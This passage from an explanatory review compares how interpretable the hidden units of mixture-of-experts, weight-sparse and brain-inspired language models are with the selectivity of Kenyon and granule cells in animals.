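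Mixture-of-experts models offer more direct evidence. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that hidden units inside experts are significantly less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward layers. It also suggests treating a whole expert as an understandable module, because the router sends it only related tokens. *RouterInterp* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this second claim. For each expert, it identified the 20 autoencoder features that best predict when the router will choose that expert. These features were more alike than a random collection but still covered many separate subjects. Both findings can be true, since an expert that covers many subjects could consist of units that each cover a narrow range.

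### Giving each unit fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited connections much more than activity. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, while one activation in four could be nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks.

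These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One hidden unit in the first layer is positive for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

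Across the full training data, some nodes in this circuit had exactly one meaning but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that their layers were too narrow. Their models also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

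They also found that with sparse weights, more units could be active before features became polysemantic. This suggests that the number of connections matters at least as much as the number of active units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result from circuits to single weights. In that study, people could give a specific explanation for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, but not in an ordinary model.

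### A language model with brain-like connections

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) designed a language model to resemble a brain more closely. Its activations are sparse and never negative, and it has separate excitatory and inhibitory circuits. Besides its trained weights, it has temporary connections that change as it reads. These follow a Hebbian rule, in which the connection from one unit to another strengthens in proportion to the product of their activities. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the model performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size.

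Kosowski and colleagues report that particular connections strengthen whenever the text concerns a particular concept, even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. This is evidence about temporary connections, which an ordinary feed-forward layer does not have. The design also differs from an ordinary transformer in so many ways that the result can't show whether sparse activity was responsible.

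### How mixed are the responses of single cells?

None of these studies compares the clarity of hidden units with that of Kenyon cells or granule cells, so any comparison has to combine separate experiments. The weight-sparse transformer is the closest match in number of connections. Its two hidden units and two attention channels that recognise quotation marks have 41 connections in total, or about ten each, counting both inputs and outputs. A Kenyon cell has about six inputs and a granule cell about four. But the transformer's few connections result from training, while those of a Kenyon cell are largely random. Having few connections makes it easier to trace what a unit responds to, but doesn't guarantee that it responds to a concept people recognise.

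A Kenyon cell can respond to many unrelated odours, so it looks polysemantic when its responses are classified by odour, even though it follows one simple rule in terms of its inputs. Similarly, a hidden unit computes a single weighted sum, and whether it seems to have one meaning or several depends partly on which features researchers look for.

Some granule cells combine touch, sound and vision, while many of those recorded in zebrafish responded mainly to bars moving in one direction. The zebrafish experiment varied little besides the movement of the bars, so, like the verb test, it could not have revealed responses to anything else. Researchers can check a hidden unit for unrelated responses across millions of tokens, but they can present an animal with only a limited number of stimuli during a recording. Cells may therefore appear more selective than hidden units only because they have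 been tested on fewer inputs.
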